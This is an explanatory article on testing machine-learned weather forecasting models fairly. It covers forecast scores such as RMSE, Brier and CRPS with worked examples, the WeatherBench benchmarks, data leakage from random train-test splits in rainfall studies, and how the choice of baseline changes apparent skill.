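# How to test learned weather models fairly: splits, baselines, precipitation benchmarks and the limits of single-storm evidence

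## What is compared when a learned weather model is tested?

Researchers fit learned weather models, usually neural networks, to past weather data instead of programming them with the equations of the atmosphere. Weather services have long relied on physics-based models, which solve those equations. Until 2022, learned models were far less accurate than physics-based ones. By the end of 2023, several learned models had lower average errors than the best physics-based global forecast on many measures, and developers now routinely publish such comparisons. A comparison needs two forecasts of the same weather, a score, and a record of the actual weather.

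### How each kind of model produces a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and steps the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics forward in time. The usual reference is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, has cells about 9 km across. Many cloud processes are smaller than that, so the model approximates their effect with simplified formulas. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 15-day run at this resolution takes about 52 minutes on 64 computing nodes of 128 cores each.

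A learned model uses a function fitted to past weather in place of a physics-based model's equations. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at a past moment and predicts its state a few hours later. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the prediction and the archived weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts six hours ahead at each step and takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and produces a 31-hour forecast by chaining a 24-hour, a 6-hour and a 1-hour step. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, but the trained model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

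Both kinds of model need a starting state, but no network of instruments measures the whole atmosphere. Weather centres estimate its state by data assimilation, in which an algorithm uses the latest observations to correct a short physics-based forecast from the previous cycle. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. ECMWF produces one every six hours for its live forecasts. It has also run one fixed version of its system over past decades to produce ERA5, a reanalysis with hourly maps back to 1940 at a spacing of roughly 30 km. Most learned models train on ERA5 and start their forecasts from ERA5 or a live analysis, so they depend on a physics-based model for both their training data and their starting state.

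Learned weather models have begun to depend less on conventional analyses. Waiting for the traditional systems' data adds a delay of roughly six hours, according to Gizmodo, which cites Google. Google's WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, still uses a conventional analysis, but Google also gives it live images from geostationary satellites, starts a new forecast every hour, and trains it directly on weather station measurements.

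HRES and GraphCast each produce one forecast per run. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting state grow, and a single run doesn't show how large its error might be. An ensemble estimates this uncertainty by running the model many times from slightly different starting states. The IFS ensemble has one control run and 50 runs in which both the starting state and the model's physics are perturbed, the latter at random. If 15 of those 50 runs produce a gale in a town, the forecast probability of a gale there is 30%. Some learned models also produce ensembles, such as GenCast, which generates many possible forecasts with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators.

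All of these are medium-range systems, which forecast the whole globe from about one day to two weeks ahead. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that mid-latitude weather is predictable up to around 10 days ahead in practice and around 15 in principle. Nowcasting is the different task of forecasting the next few minutes to few hours, usually for rain in one region, from recent radar or satellite images. Google DeepMind's lecture slides show a regional rain nowcast reaching two hours ahead alongside the global GraphCast and GenCast, which reach 10 and 15 days. The boundary between the two tasks is loose. 9to5Google (2023) used the product name Nowcast for Google's MetNet-3, which it said combines radar, satellite and physics-based data, updates its forecast every few minutes and reaches 12 hours ahead. A good result on one task is weak evidence about the other, because the inputs, region and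 relevant scale differ.

### Four scores, worked by hand

The commonest score for a single forecast is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For $N$ forecasts $f_k$ and outcomes $o_k$,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}.$$

Suppose a model forecasts temperatures of 12, 15, 9 and 20 °C on four days and the thermometer reads 10, 15, 12 and 19 °C. The errors are 2, 0, −3 and 1 °C. The mean of their squares is 14/4 = 3.5, so the RMSE is √3.5, or about 1.9 °C. Global scores also weight each grid cell by its area, because cells on a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

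Squaring the errors favors forecasts that average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town winds of 30 m/s or 10 m/s. A model that always forecasts 20 m/s is wrong by 10 every time, so its RMSE is 10 m/s. A model that picks one of the two speeds at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 otherwise, so its RMSE is about 14 m/s. The forecast of 20 has the lower RMSE, although a wind of 20 never occurs. This average over all possible outcomes is called the conditional mean, and a network trained on squared error learns to output it. Its forecast maps therefore get smoother as lead time, the interval between the start of the forecast and the moment it is for, increases.

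Forecasts of probabilities need other scores. For an event that either happens ($y_k=1$) or does not ($y_k=0$), with forecast probability $p_k$, the Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k-y_k)^2.$$

If a model forecasts rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for four days and it rains only on the first, the squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.36. The Brier score is their mean, 0.125, and a perfect score is zero. The Brier score is proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

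The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to a quantity such as temperature. For a complete forecast distribution it equals the Brier score for "no more than $z$ degrees", added up over every possible threshold $z$. WeatherBench 2 estimates it from the $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ of an ensemble:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m-o|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}|x_m-x_n|.$$

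The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome. The second, which is subtracted to give credit for spread, is half the average distance between members. If three members forecast 10, 11 and 15 °C and the temperature reaches 14 °C, their distances from the outcome are 4, 3 and 1, which average 2.67. The distances between members are 1, 4 and 5, which average 3.33, and half of that is 1.67. The CRPS is 2.67 minus 1.67, or 1.0 °C. A tighter ensemble of 11, 12 and 13 has the same mean but scores worse, at 1.33, because the outcome fell outside it. If the temperature had reached only 12 °C, the tighter ensemble would have scored 0 and the wider one 0.33. With so few members, a one-day value is very noisy and can even be negative, so only averages over many cases mean much. For a single forecast, the second term disappears and the CRPS is the absolute error, which puts single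 forecasts and ensembles on the same scale.

A skill score turns any of these into a comparison with a baseline, the forecast that the new model has to beat:

$$\mathrm{Skill}=1-\frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

If it rains on one day in four in the long run, a baseline that forecasts a 0.25 probability of rain every day gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on the four days above. The model's skill is then 1 − 0.125/0.1875, or 0.33, meaning its Brier score is a third lower than the baseline's. Against a baseline that also scored 0.125, the same model would have a skill of zero, so a skill score means little unless the baseline is stated. Google reports that WeatherNext 3 cut the Brier score and CRPS for precipitation by up to 50% compared with physics-based baselines, which is a skill of up to 0.5. That test used IMERG, a satellite-based record of rainfall, as the truth.

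Other scores have narrower uses. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the distribution beyond a threshold fixed in advance. Many rain benchmarks use the critical success index, which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms.

### The choices around the score, and the design of WeatherBench 2

With the score settled, anyone who compares two forecasts still has to decide four things:

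- which past weather the developers keep out of training and tuning;
- which baseline the new model has to beat;
- which dataset counts as the truth, or verification reference;
- which cases enter the score.

Each of these can change the test's conclusion even if the model stays the same. A benchmark publicly fixes some or all of them so that different groups' results are comparable.

The first WeatherBench, from 2020, did this for the early learned models. According to a talk by Rasp, it scored four variables against ERA5 on a 5.625° grid, with cells about 600 km wide at the equator. That grid was far too coarse for the models that followed. In 2023 a group from Google Research, Google DeepMind and ECMWF released WeatherBench 2, with public data, open evaluation code and a website of scores.

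Rasp and colleagues chose 2020 as the test year for WeatherBench 2 because forecasts from many learned models already existed for it, and because this left later years free for independent tests. They prescribe the targets, but developers choose their own inputs, resolution and training data, provided they avoid overfitting. GraphCast's developers trained the version in the benchmark on data from 1979 to 2019, while Pangu-Weather's developers stopped at 2017 and kept 2019 for tuning. WeatherBench 2 therefore ranks whole forecasting systems. It cannot show whether one network architecture is better than another, since a model may rank higher only because it was trained on more recent data.

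HRES is the baseline for single forecasts and the IFS ensemble for probabilistic ones. A lower baseline is climatology, the average weather for the date and hour, which the benchmark computes from ERA5 for 1990 to 2019. Because starting from ERA5 is an advantage, Rasp and colleagues also include forecasts that ECMWF ran from ERA5 starting states with the older IFS version used to produce ERA5. At 00 UTC, the ERA5 analysis uses observations from up to nine hours after the nominal start of the forecast, compared with three hours for the live analysis. The choice of starting hour, which changes how far past the start these observations extend, made a difference of up to 5% in GraphCast's RMSE. But versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from live analyses scored much the same as the originals, so the later observations probably do not account for their good results.

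The data used as truth depend on the model being tested. The *Headline scorecards (2020)* from Google Research compare operational models with ECMWF's live analysis and all others with ERA5. If HRES were scored against ERA5, it would show an error at its start time, before it had forecast anything. For precipitation, however, every model is scored against ERA5. Rasp and colleagues call that part a placeholder because ERA5's rainfall often differs widely from gauge and radar measurements.

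The benchmark scores forecasts over the whole globe from all 732 start times at 00 and 12 UTC in 2020. The evaluation code first averages forecasts and truth onto a common 1.5° grid of 240 by 121 points, so that a coarse model is not penalized for its resolution. However, a fine model then gets no credit for detail smaller than about 170 km. Rasp and colleagues consider one year enough for most of their scores but not for hurricanes or heat waves. *Extreme Weather Bench*, by McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), instead selects heat waves, freezes, severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) from 2020 to 2024 and checks forecasts against direct observations where possible.

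The results appear as a scorecard, a table with a row for each model and a column for each lead time. Each cell gives the model's score for one variable, and the cell's colour shows the percentage difference from HRES or, for probabilistic forecasts, from the IFS ensemble. That percentage is the skill score with its sign reversed.

In the 2023 results, the ranking of models depended heavily on the score. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi (from Fudan University) and NeuralGCM, a Google hybrid of a physical solver and learned components, all did well against HRES on RMSE. So did the plain average of the 50 IFS ensemble members, which overtook HRES after about two days for pressure and temperature and after about 12 hours for wind and humidity. From somewhere between day three and day six, the average also had lower errors than the single-forecast learned models. It is not a realistic state of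 the atmosphere, but it scores well because RMSE favours the conditional mean. For daily rainfall, Rasp and colleagues used a score based on three categories (dry, light and heavy), which penalises smooth forecasts, and HRES came first. When they scored the same rain forecasts by RMSE, the order of the models reversed.

The forecasts are public, so others can rescore them. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) used statistical correction to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, then took the mean CRPS. This removes some of the advantage a model gets from training on a particular error measure. GraphCast still beat ECMWF's physics-based model, which is better evidence for GraphCast than the RMSE result alone.

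### WeatherBench-X and what the benchmark holds now

WeatherBench-X is the successor to the WeatherBench 2 evaluation code. According to Google Research's *WeatherBench-X* documentation, the WeatherBench 2 benchmark remains active and now runs on it. WeatherBench 2 compared one gridded map with another, and the main addition in WeatherBench-X is support for scattered observations, such as those from weather stations and satellites.

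Google Research's *Evaluate against sparse observations* demonstrates the procedure with an example. The code loads weather station reports, finds the forecast grid point nearest to each station, computes the errors and groups them by lead time. For two HRES runs on 1 January 2020, the temperature RMSE is about 3.6 °C at both 6 and 12 hours. That figure is a poor measure of HRES's accuracy because the example uses a copy of the forecast on the old 5.625° grid, where the nearest point can be hundreds of kilometres from the station.

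WeatherBench-X can also account for the delay before a forecast becomes available, by scoring the latest run that was available at each moment. HRES output arrives just under six hours after its nominal start, according to Google Research's *Handle forecast latency*, so a three-hour HRES forecast arrives after the time it predicts. At 12 UTC the newest available run is the one from 06 UTC, and a user who wants the weather at 18 UTC must rely on a 12-hour forecast. Accounting for the delay matters most at short lead times and for models that start every hour.

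Researchers outside Google have adopted the software. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), for instance, used WeatherBench-X for its whole comparison. Two groups that share a toolkit compute the RMSE in the same way, but they can still choose different baselines, regions and years.

The 2023 paper covered six learned or hybrid models, and Google Research's *FAQ* now describes fourteen. The additions are GenCast, Stormer, HEAL-ViT, ArchesWeather, WeatherMesh 4, Baguan, Aurora and FGN, and several of them produce ensembles. WeatherNext 3 is not among the fourteen. For an outside check on it, Google points to a live benchmark run by the company Brightband.

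The test years have changed less, and the headline scorecards still cover 2020. File names in Google Research's *Official Evaluation* guide point to archived HRES forecasts for 2016 to 2022 and Pangu-Weather forecasts for 2018 to 2022, but only 2020 for FuXi and some other models, so those files do not allow a comparison of all the models over several years. The scorecards also compare models with the physics-based HRES forecasts of 2020, which are now out of date. ECMWF updates the IFS once or twice a year, and since 2023 HRES has existed only as the control run of the ensemble.

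The entries also differ in how their training data relate to the test year. GenCast's developers trained a separate version for each evaluation year, using data up to the year before. The company WindBorne trained WeatherMesh 4 on data from 1971 to 2019 and from 2021 to 2023, the three years after the test year.

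## How should training and test data be separated?

Developers fit a learned model to one part of the weather archive, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. Most also keep a third part, the validation set, for decisions such as how large to make the network and when to stop training. Weather cases are too closely related to be split among these sets at random, as cases can be in many other uses of machine learning. When a monsoon depression crosses Bangladesh, most of the country's rain gauges record rain on the same day, and a random split puts some of those readings in the training set and the rest in the test set. A model can then get the test readings right by memorising which days were wet in the training set, without any ability to forecast. This is an example of leakage, which means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training or tuning.

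Weather at neighbouring moments is related too. Choma, Šimánek and Bartel (2023) trained a rain nowcasting model on Czech radar images, which arrive every ten minutes. Two consecutive sequences show the same clouds, slightly displaced, so a model that has memorised one can make a good guess at the other. Overlapping sequences also make an archive look larger than it is. *Just Weather Scoring* (Wiese, Schusterbauer and colleagues, 2026) lists 402,500 training sequences from SEVIR, a public archive of US radar and satellite images, but they come from only 16,100 weather events, each cut into 25 overlapping windows. If developers randomly assigned windows, rather than whole events, to the training and test sets, almost every test window would have near-copies in the training set.

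### What a random split did to rainfall forecasts in Bangladesh

*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak using daily readings from 35 stations in Bangladesh between 1948 and 2014. At the end of each day, the models forecast whether a station would get at least 1 mm of rain the next day, and how much rain would fall. Some models received only the station's code and the date, with no weather data. Without a leak, such a model can learn little beyond where and in which season it tends to rain.

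The two main tests used a random split and a temporal split. The random split put 80% of the readings into training and 20% into the test set. The temporal split used 1948–1999 for training and the years from 2005 onwards for testing, with a five-year gap to limit any dependence between the two periods.

For the wet-or-dry forecasts, they report the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen wet day a higher chance of rain than a randomly chosen dry day. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For rainfall amounts, they report R², the share of the variation in rainfall that the forecast explains. R² is negative when the forecast is worse than always predicting the average.

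Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.849 in the temporal split when given only place and date. In the random split, its AUC was 0.867 and its R² rose from 0.081 to 0.164. The date was more useful there because the training set included about 80% of the other stations' readings for any test day. Readings from the same day are correlated, with a median correlation between two stations of 0.31 for rainfall amounts and 0.51 for wet or dry.

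To confirm the cause, Alve and colleagues gave the model the leaked information directly, as the average rainfall at all the other stations on the day being forecast, which no real forecaster could know. In the temporal split, this raised the AUC from 0.849 to 0.921 and R² from 0.081 to 0.366. It helped less in the random split, raising the AUC from 0.867 to 0.916 and R² from 0.164 to 0.343, as expected if the model already had some of that information. Switching from the temporal to the random split, without the added rainfall data, improved the scores by about a quarter as much as adding the data to the temporal split did.

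Other methods were more vulnerable. The table gives the AUC for several of them and includes a third test, which used later years at stations absent from the training data. Climatology here is the long-run frequency of wet days for the station and time of year.

| Method and inputs | Random split | Later years | Later years, new stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
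| Logistic regression, place and date | 0.562 | 0.580 | 0.578 |
| Decision tree, place and date | 0.870 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Random forest, place and date | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| Logistic regression, recent rain added | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Random forest, recent rain added | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Gradient boosting, recent rain added | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.877 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.889 in the random split using only place and date. No method in this comparison scored that high on later years, even with the past week's rainfall as input. On later years the same random forest scored 0.835, below climatology. Someone who saw only the random-split results would wrongly conclude that the date predicts tomorrow's rain better than today's rain does. In a later experiment, a model tested in time order reached 0.896, but it could use the rain that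 other stations had recorded by the time of the forecast.

Leakage explains only part of the random forest's drop. A tree that splits on the year treats every year after 1999 like the last years of its training data, and Alve and colleagues found that gradient boosting forecast later years better without the station code and year. But the later years were slightly easier for climatology to predict, which should have made the drop smaller. The experiment with the other stations' rainfall is therefore clearer evidence of leakage, and the drop from 0.889 to 0.835 roughly indicates its total effect.

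How much a random split inflates a score depends on whether the method can memorise single dates. Trees can isolate a particular day, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth trend to the date, and it gained nothing from the random split. Models that also had recent rainfall scored about the same in all three tests, and their real skill was modest. On later years, gradient boosting with recent rainfall had a Brier score 7.4% lower than climatology's (95% interval 6.4% to 8.8%).

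The choice of split changed whether a random forest beat climatology at predicting monthly rainfall totals. With only place and date as inputs, the forest had an average error 6.6 mm lower than climatology's in the random split but 6.8 mm higher in the temporal split.

### Years, blocks, gaps and episodes

The simplest remedy is to hold out whole years, as WeatherBench 2 does with 2020. Training and test data are then adjacent in time only at the turn of the year, and both sets contain every season. But the test covers only a year or two, and the weather differs from year to year. Veillette, Kurdzo and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction*, introduced TorNet, a collection of US radar images for training models to detect tornadoes. They tuned their models by leaving out about two years at a time. Their neural network's AUC ranged from 0.860 to 0.895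 depending on which years they left out. On average it was 0.014 higher than a random forest's, but in 2019–2020 the random forest scored slightly higher. A benchmark that tested only on those two years would have ranked the random forest above the neural network.

Holding out years also requires a long archive. KoMet, the dataset introduced in *Benchmark Dataset for Precipitation Forecasting by Post-Processing the Numerical Weather Prediction* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2022), covers only July and August of 2020 and 2021. It is for training networks to correct the rain forecasts of the Korean weather service's physics-based model, a task called post-processing. Holding out one summer would have halved the training data, and Kim and colleagues also worried that the weather would differ between separate months or years. They instead repeated a cycle of about four days for training, two for validation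 and two for testing, which spread roughly 31 test days over both summers.

Short blocks put many test days next to a training day with the same weather, while long blocks may leave a whole part of the season out of one of the sets. For the final test on TorNet, Veillette and colleagues chose a 20-day cycle, counted from 1 January each year. Storms that begin in the first 17 days go into the training set, and those that begin in the last three go into the test set. This gives about 54 test days a year, spread across all seasons and the full archive. They assigned each storm episode as a whole to one set, then deleted any training image within 30 minutes and 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude of a test image.

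That last step removes near-copies, but a weather system that produces tornadoes can last for days and cross several states, so both sets can still contain images of the same system. The scores suggest that this overlap did little harm. The network's AUC was 0.874 on the interleaved test days, almost exactly its average when Veillette and colleagues held out whole years. The comparison is imperfect because the final network had more training data and they had used the whole-year scores to choose its settings. It also concerns recognising a tornado in a current image, and a forecasting model has more to gain from having seen what the same system did next.

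The overlap is easier to work out in KoMet, where Kim and colleagues assign each run of the physics-based model to a set by its start date and score forecasts up to 87 hours ahead. Suppose the cycle is exactly four training days, two validation days and two test days. A run that starts at 00 UTC on day 4, the last training day, extends to 15 UTC on day 7, the first test day. A test run from day 8 extends to day 11, the third day of the next training block. The same hour of measured rain can therefore be a target in both training and testing. In this cycle, every training run shares some hours with a test run, so deleting the overlapping runs would leave nothing to train on.

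Because runs overlap, Kim and colleagues kept each run whole, so that forecasts from one starting state never end up in two sets. This is a reasonable choice for a small archive, but any remaining leak favours the networks over the raw forecast, which needs no training set. The best network's critical success index for rain was 0.314, against 0.263 for the raw forecast, and some of that lead may come from leakage.

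A blackout gap, a period left out of both sets, prevents this kind of overlap. *RainPro-8* (Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues, 2025) forecasts rain over Europe up to eight hours ahead. It uses cycles of 12 days for training, two for validation and two for testing, with 12-hour blackouts between them. Each sample spans about ten hours, from the oldest satellite image in the input to the last radar image in the forecast, so samples on either side of a blackout have no images in common. All the data come from a single year, December 2023 to November 2024. The roughly 45 test days cover every season, but only once, and the training set contains days from those same seasons, so the test can't show how the model would do in a year with different weather.

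Twelve hours is also short compared with a spell of wet weather. Choma and colleagues divided their Czech archive, which ran from October 2015 to July 2020, into rain episodes, starting a new one only after at least 24 hours without a rainy radar image. They chose 24 hours by trial, so that memorising one episode would not help with the next. The 275 episodes had a median length of 78 hours and a mean of 112. These figures suggest that a 12-hour blackout in central Europe will often fall in the middle of an episode. The clouds will have moved on by the end of the blackout, but the wind direction and the type of air may not have changed.

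Splitting by episode follows the weather more closely than splitting by a fixed calendar. Choma and colleagues randomly assigned 198 episodes to training, 35 to validation and 42 to testing. Seasonal coverage therefore depends on chance, and 42 test episodes average only about ten per season. The method also needs a small region. It is nearly always raining somewhere on a continent, so an archive like the one used by Pablos Sarabia and colleagues would hardly ever contain a 24-hour dry break between episodes.

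Some researchers accept more leakage in return for better coverage. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, forecast strong wind and heavy rain at stations in south-eastern France with three years of data. They randomly assigned whole calendar dates, 85% to training, 10% to validation and 5% to testing, and used only forecasts whose six hourly targets fell on the same date. This keeps the most similar samples together and gives each season a fair chance of appearing in the test set. But with 85% of dates in training, about 98% of test dates should have a training date immediately before or after them. The test set's approximately 220,000 wind samples also come from only about 55 dates. Baggio and Muzy used the same split to compare how well two training methods handle rare events, so leakage matters less for that comparison than it would for a claim about absolute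 accuracy.

### Leaks that a clean split does not stop

Test data can influence a model even if the model never trains on them. Kim and colleagues rescale each input variable by its smallest and largest values in the entire dataset, including the test days. The effect is probably tiny but easy to avoid. Alve and colleagues computed their climatologies from training readings alone, and they recommend doing the same for any rescaling.

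Tuning on the test set is a more serious problem. A model that outputs a probability of heavy rain needs a threshold above which it issues a warning, and the best threshold for one set of days depends partly on chance. For days with at least 44 mm of rain, Alve and colleagues chose this threshold on the test set, and they acknowledge that the result is an upper bound. Even so, the model detected only 37% of those days, and 73% of its warnings were false alarms. Pablos Sarabia and colleagues correctly chose their thresholds on the validation set.

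Validation scores can't replace test scores, because developers have already used the validation set to make choices. Baggio and Muzy stopped training when the error on their validation dates stopped improving, then reported scores for the validation and test dates together. Almost two-thirds of the scored cases came from the validation set. They combined the sets because the test set alone gave noisier estimates, they had done little tuning, and the ranking was the same on both sets. The reported skill may still be slightly too high.

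A test set can also become a less reliable test when a whole field reuses it. Wiese and colleagues compare their nowcasting model with ten earlier ones on SEVIR. They use a split from a 2024 paper and take most of the earlier models' scores from the literature. This makes the scores comparable, but each new group starts from the ideas that did well on those same test storms. Wiese and colleagues also compared versions of their own model on 512 samples, apparently from the test set, and say they followed earlier work in doing so.

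When Wiese and colleagues repeated an evaluation of 512 samples eight times, the CRPS varied with a standard deviation of 0.0005. If a group tried ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores varied independently by this amount, the best score would on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. By this rough estimate, the winner would appear to be ahead by about 0.0008 through luck alone.

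For comparison, Wiese and colleagues' chosen training objective beat its closest rival by 0.0005 (0.0178 against 0.0183) at their usual number of sampling steps. If both versions were tested on the same 512 samples, much of the chance variation would cancel out, so the true risk is smaller than this calculation implies. Their main results use the full test set, which reduces the risk further. On that set, their largest model scores 0.0175 and the best earlier model 0.0182, a small enough lead that testing on new storms would be a useful check.

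WeatherBench 2 has the same weakness. Since 2023, every developer has been able to see which designs did well on the weather of 2020. If developers drop the ideas that scored badly, the 2020 results influence later models even when nobody trains on that year.

Moving to a newer test year helps, but then the models' training data end at different times. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on 2022 weather. The training data ended in 2018 for GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, in 2019 for U-Cast, and in 2021 for Google's WeatherNext 2. None of these three models trained on data from 2022, so there is no leakage in the strict sense. But the climate is warming, and WeatherNext 2 had three more years of recent weather in its training data than GenCast-mini.

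The difference in training periods matters particularly for extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues studied temperatures and winds that broke the local record for 1979–2021. The June 2021 heat wave in western North America fell within WeatherNext 2's training period but came more than two years after GenCast-mini's had ended. The same temperature in 2022 could therefore be far outside GenCast-mini's training data but close to an example in WeatherNext 2's. WeatherNext 2 also starts from a different analysis, and GenCast-mini has a coarser grid than the full GenCast. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that an advantage for WeatherNext 2 can't be credited to its design alone. Isolating the effect of design would require retraining all the models with the same final year, but the study was limited to publicly available forecast archives and trained models.

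Training data can also run past the test year, as they do for WindBorne's WeatherMesh 4. A ten-day forecast that starts on 31 December 2020 covers dates in January 2021, so unless WindBorne left a gap between the test and training periods, the training set contains the weather used to score that forecast. This affects only the last few forecasts of the year, but a model trained on data from both sides of 2020 has also learned the climate of the years just after the test, which no forecaster had in 2020. The effect on a five-day forecast is probably small, but the score no longer measures how well a model trained only on past data predicts later weather.

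### Forecasts issued before the weather happens

The strictest way to hold out data is to issue the forecast before the weather happens. If developers submit the forecast to an outside body that stores it, they can't have trained on the outcome, tuned a threshold to it or used it to rescale their inputs. A live forecast also has to start from observations that have already arrived, so it can't benefit from the later ones included in ERA5.

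ECMWF has run a contest on this principle, the AI Weather Quest, since 2025. Entrants submit probability forecasts every week for periods about three and four weeks ahead, and ECMWF scores them once the weather is known. Forecasts have little skill at that range, and a good result is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the next few days. Brightband's live benchmark is closer to what medium-range models are built to do, and the official verification of a hurricane season also tests forecasts issued in real time.

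A live test, however, takes a year to collect a year of results, and by then the developers may have replaced the model. If they update it halfway through, the final score combines results from two systems. In a live contest with many entrants and a short season, the winner is still likely to have been lucky as well as good, like the best of ten equal versions in the calculation above. A second season with the same models would show how much of the lead was luck.

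## What should a learned model have to beat?

Even with clean test data, a model's skill depends on the baseline, and beating each baseline supports a different claim. The usual baselines can be roughly ranked, from forecasts that anyone could make from a table of past weather up to the forecast that a weather service issues after its staff have looked at all the models.

### The ladder of baselines

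A model that beats climatology has some information about the particular day, provided the baseline accounts for the season. A baseline that pools the whole year gives the same forecast in January and July, so a model can beat it just by distinguishing winter from summer. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) calls the pooled version a rather weak competitor and adds a seasonal one. On the 2020 forecasts in WeatherBench 2, HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all beat the seasonal baseline for sea-level pressure out to ten days. For temperature and wind near the ground, their advantage had disappeared by about day ten.

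A persistence forecast uses the current weather as the prediction. Suppose departures from climatology have variance $\sigma^2$, and today's departure has correlation $\rho$ with the departure at the forecast time. Climatology then has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, and persistence has $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Persistence is better while $\rho$ is above 0.5, but its error is twice that of climatology when $\rho$ falls to zero. Multiplying today's departure by $\rho$ reduces the error to $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$, which is never worse than either. This damped version is therefore the better test of whether a model can forecast change.

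For rain in the next hour or two, a stronger baseline moves the last radar image along its recent path. Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *IRENE*, built one for Italy with pysteps, an open-source library. An optical-flow algorithm compares successive radar images and estimates how fast, and in which direction, the rain is moving at each point. The simplest nowcast shifts the rain accordingly. Camilletti and colleagues used STEPS, which turns this into an ensemble:

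- It separates the rain field into six levels of detail, from broad areas to small cells.
- A statistical model evolves each level separately.
- Random noise and small changes to the motion make the ensemble members differ.
- A final adjustment matches the distribution of rain rates to the observed one.

A model that beats STEPS has done more than follow existing rain. It may have forecast the rain's growth and decay, or estimated the uncertainty better. In forecasts two hours ahead, IRENE, the learned model that Camilletti and colleagues tested, beat STEPS with a CRPS of 0.55 mm per hour, compared with 0.64 for STEPS.

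Their other baseline, Google DeepMind's nowcasting model DGMR, shows that a learned baseline can also be weak. Its developers had trained it on British radar, and Camilletti and colleagues ran it in Italy without retraining. It had the worst CRPS at every lead time up to its 90-minute limit. They rightly treat this as evidence about moving a model between countries, not about DGMR's design.

The next baseline is a raw physics-based forecast, such as HRES or the IFS ensemble. Beating it shows that a network fitted to past weather can outperform a solver of the physical equations on the variable and score tested. Weather services usually correct systematic errors in the raw output before publishing it, and this post-processed forecast is a harder baseline.

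A consensus, which averages several models, is often harder still to beat. If two models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.6, their average has a mean squared error 20% lower than either model's. A model that loses to a consensus may still be useful, because adding it can reduce the consensus's error. Hurricane forecasters have a consensus called HCCA, which weights models by their past errors.

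The human forecast is at the top because forecasters can consult everything below it. A model that beats it has outperformed the whole forecasting process, including the forecasters' corrections. An expert's preference for a model's output is weaker evidence. In the 2021 study that introduced DGMR, more than 50 meteorologists usually ranked its nowcasts above those of two other methods, but they did not issue their own forecasts for comparison.

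### One model, six skill scores

The table shows how much the choice of baseline changes the apparent skill of a three-day temperature forecast. The model's CRPS is 0.75 °C in every row.

| Baseline | Baseline's CRPS | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.50 °C | 70% |
| Climatology | 1.50 °C | 50% |
| Raw physics-based ensemble | 1.00 °C | 25% |
| Post-processed ensemble | 0.86 °C | 13% |
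| Consensus | 0.80 °C | 6% |
| Human forecast | 0.75 °C | 0% |

Most of these scores are invented, but the ratios between the model, the raw ensemble and the post-processed ensemble are real. They come from *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which tested temperature forecasts over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than the raw IFS ensemble's. A simple statistical correction lowered the IFS ensemble's CRPS by 14%. WeatherNext 2's skill relative to the corrected ensemble is therefore 1 − 0.75/0.86, or about 13%.

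The change is larger for WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Its lead falls from 17% over the raw ensemble to between 3% and 4% over the corrected one. Comparing it only with the raw ensemble would therefore hide that a physics-based forecast, with a correction that takes little compute, was almost as good on average.

Weak baselines have already misled a related field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed studies that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. They set two conditions for a fair comparison: the two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the problem. Of the 76 articles that reported beating a standard method, 60 broke at least one condition.

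McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger baselines to repeat the main comparison from each of ten articles. The standard method performed better in seven. One learned solver had been 24 times faster than its original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one.

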